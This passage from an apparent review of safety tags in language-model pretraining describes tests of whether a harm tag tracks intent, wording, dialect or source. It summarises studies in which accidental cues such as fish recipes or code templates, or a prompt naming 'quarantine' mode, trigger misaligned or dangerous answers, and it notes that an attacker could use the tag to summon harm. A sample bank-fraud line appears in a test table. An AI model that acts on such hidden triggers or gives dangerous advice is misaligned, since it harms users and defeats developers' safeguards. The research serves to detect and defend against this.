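Human labels can have this bias too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a 2019 study in which raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. In a 2022 study, raters with more racist beliefs rated African American English as toxic more often and anti-Black language less often. People who label test passages should therefore know each passage's dialect and context, and some of them should speak that dialect.

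### Matched pairs and independent labels

A more direct test uses pairs of passages that differ in only one respect.

| What differs | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. | If a caller claims to work for the bank and asks for the code on your phone, hang up. |
| Wording | Tell the old cow you work for the damn bank, then ask for the code on her phone. | Tell her you work for the bank, then ask for the code on her phone. |
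| Dialect | Ain't nobody at the bank ever asked me for no code. | Nobody at the bank has ever asked me for a code. |
| Source | The fraudster's line under the heading of a hacking forum | The fraudster's line under the heading of a gardening club |

For each pair, the developer divides the tag's probability after the first passage by its probability after the second. If tags appear at random positions, the 5% insertion rate cancels out. If the model has learned that the tag marks help in causing harm, the ratio should be far above 1 for intent and close to 1 for the other three. If it has learned that the tag marks rude words, the ratio should be close to 1 for intent and far above 1 for wording. When the tag comes before the text, the developer can instead compare each passage's probability after the harmful tag with its probability after the safe tag.

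A single pair is weak evidence, because any two sentences differ in small ways. Suppose the natural logarithm of the ratio varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 pairs, the average is accurate to about ±0.2, so the developer could detect a ratio of 1.25. With ten pairs, the ratio would have to be about 2 for the developer to detect it.

In the source test, the tag's probability should differ between headings at the start of the passage, because a heading is evidence about the text to come. By the end, the model has the whole passage to go on, so the heading should matter little. A large remaining difference suggests that the tag stands for the type of website.

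Dialect pairs are hard to write because a translation often changes the meaning or sounds unnatural. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reduces this problem by keeping only the pairs that annotators find natural and on which the model's predictions are stable. In that study of six language models, grammatical features such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest bias. Changing one feature at a time would show which ones raise the tag's probability.

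The next test compares the tag's probability with human labels. The developer can reuse the hand-labelled sample used to set the threshold, provided the model didn't train on those passages. The passages where the people and the scorer disagree are the most informative. If the tag's probability follows the scorer on nearly all of them, the model has copied the scorer's mistakes, and better labels are likely to help more than a different tag position or a longer training run.

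### Held-out harms and shuffled tags

If a model has learned that a tag marks help in causing harm, it should also apply the tag to kinds of harm that were not tagged in training. To test this with fraud, a developer can remove every fraud passage from the training data for a test run. Leaving the passages in without tags would teach the model that fraud is safe. The developer then measures the probability the model gives the tag on fraud passages, and compares it with that of a model trained on tagged fraud. Fraud manuals share some vocabulary with other crime writing, so the test should also include harmless crime reports.

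O'Brien and colleagues provide indirect evidence that such generalisation is only partial. In a reinforcement-learning version of their new-token experiment, they first trained some models on documents about one kind of unsafe behaviour under the token, and others on documents about three kinds. They then rewarded each model for dangerous advice while the token was in the prompt, and tested it without the token. Only the mixture of all three kinds kept bad behaviour near its lowest level in every run. The mixture may have worked because it covered more kinds of harm, or simply because its documents were more varied.

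A control with shuffled tags shows how much of an effect depends on the tags' meaning. The developer assigns the same number of tags to randomly chosen passages and trains a second model. If attacks fail as often against this model as against the one trained with the real tags, the benefit must come from something other than the tags' meaning, such as beam search.

A narrower shuffle can test whether the model learned to recognize harm or only topic. Suppose 30% of the medical passages and 2% of the cookery passages have a harmful tag. The developer keeps those percentages but assigns the tags at random within each subject. A model trained on these tags can learn which subjects are risky, but not which passages within a subject are harmful. If it does as well as the model trained on the real tags, the comparison gives no evidence that the original model learned more than the topic.

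Such controls can considerably change the interpretation of a result. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents that gave their token a harmless meaning. The token made an AI system relate every question to baking in one set of documents and to the Golden Gate Bridge in another, and in a third it had no effect. After fine-tuning on risky advice, these models showed 13 points less bad behaviour on broad tests than the baseline. Documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by 20 points. If the two baselines are comparable, about two thirds of the effect didn't require descriptions of unsafe behaviour.

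Finally, the developer repeats the tests after fine-tuning on harmless data and after fine-tuning on any data that might contain harmful examples. The ratios for matched pairs are more informative here than the tag's average probability, since SafeBeam uses only the ranking. If the intent ratio falls towards 1 while the wording ratio rises, the tag has come to track harm less and rudeness more.

### Does a tag confine harm or make it easier to summon?

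A tag could limit harmful behaviour to contexts where the tag is present, so that the model behaves well without it. An attacker could also use the tag to elicit harmful behaviour, as they could with the token for the most toxic group in the *Quark* experiments. The same model could therefore be safer by default but more dangerous with the tag.

The new token that O'Brien and colleagues introduced only partly confined bad behaviour. After fine-tuning the model on dangerous advice, they told it in ordinary words, without the token, that it was in a special mode.

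| Mode named in the prompt | Dangerous advice | Bad behaviour on broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

The word "quarantine" brought the rate of dangerous advice back to about 49%, the rate for the model without the explanatory documents. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts had produced such advice between 0% and 2% of the time, so a test at that stage would have missed the leak.

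Adding more documents did not reliably strengthen the boundary either. The benefit peaked at 300 million tokens, and dangerous advice rose again from 26% to 38% with 1.8 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the examples of bad behaviour became more salient to the model than the condition attached to them.

A model can learn to behave harmfully in a particular context even when nobody tags the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed a remark about boredom on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed code containing security holes with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the insecure code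 made up 90% of the mixture, at most 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, compared with 25.0% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template.

In these experiments, fish and code templates worked as accidental tags. Harmful passages in a pretraining corpus also share subjects, layouts and styles, and the model may connect harmful behaviour with those features as well as the official tag. Blocking the tag doesn't stop anyone from using these other cues in a prompt. Further training may not remove the associations either, since Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to code-related prompts after fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples.

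A cue's effect can depend less on its meaning than on how closely it resembles the training context. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) studies a method in which prompts request a bad trait during fine-tuning so that the model shows less of it later. After models were fine-tuned on insecure code this way, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out broader bad behaviour. So a developer can't assume that an instruction such as "this is not harmful" will act like a safe tag.

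Some evidence also suggests that typing a tag doesn't always help an attacker. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) marks dual-use knowledge with a special token that the provider leaves out when the model is in use. Without the token, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 86.3% of hazardous biology questions and answered 89.2% of general questions correctly. When a user typed the token into a hazardous question, refusals rose slightly to 88.8%. When the tokenizer split the typed token's name into ordinary pieces, refusals rose to 97.3%. The mark seems to have worked as a warning in this model, perhaps because of its refusal training. The result doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the weights.

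More harmful text in pretraining does not always leave the finished model worse. Tice and colleagues added untagged, invented documents about badly behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data. The base model trained on them chose bad actions 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the one trained without them. After identical post-training, the model trained on the documents chose bad actions less often than the other. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also found that some other ways of adding such untagged documents did cause lasting harm.

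Some designs use a control that users can't type, such as the separate control input of Castillo and colleagues. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes work by other researchers who replaced the written prompt with a small set of frozen extra weights, and who reported fewer unexpected triggers.

A developer can measure both effects for a harmfulness tag by adapting the six kinds of prompt in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). These are no system prompt, an irrelevant one, a negated one, one on a related subject, one that shares keywords with the training prompt and one that copies its structure. The developer would also include the actual harmful tag and the tag's name in ordinary letters, then give the same harmful requests to the tagged model and to an otherwise identical model without tags.

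The untagged model shows how much harm the prompts elicit by themselves. If the tagged model is safer than the untagged one under every prompt except the one with the real token, the tag has confined the harmful behaviour to that token, which the provider can block. If the tagged model is also more harmful under the keyword and structure prompts, tagging has made the behaviour easier to elicit in ways that blocking the token won't prevent.
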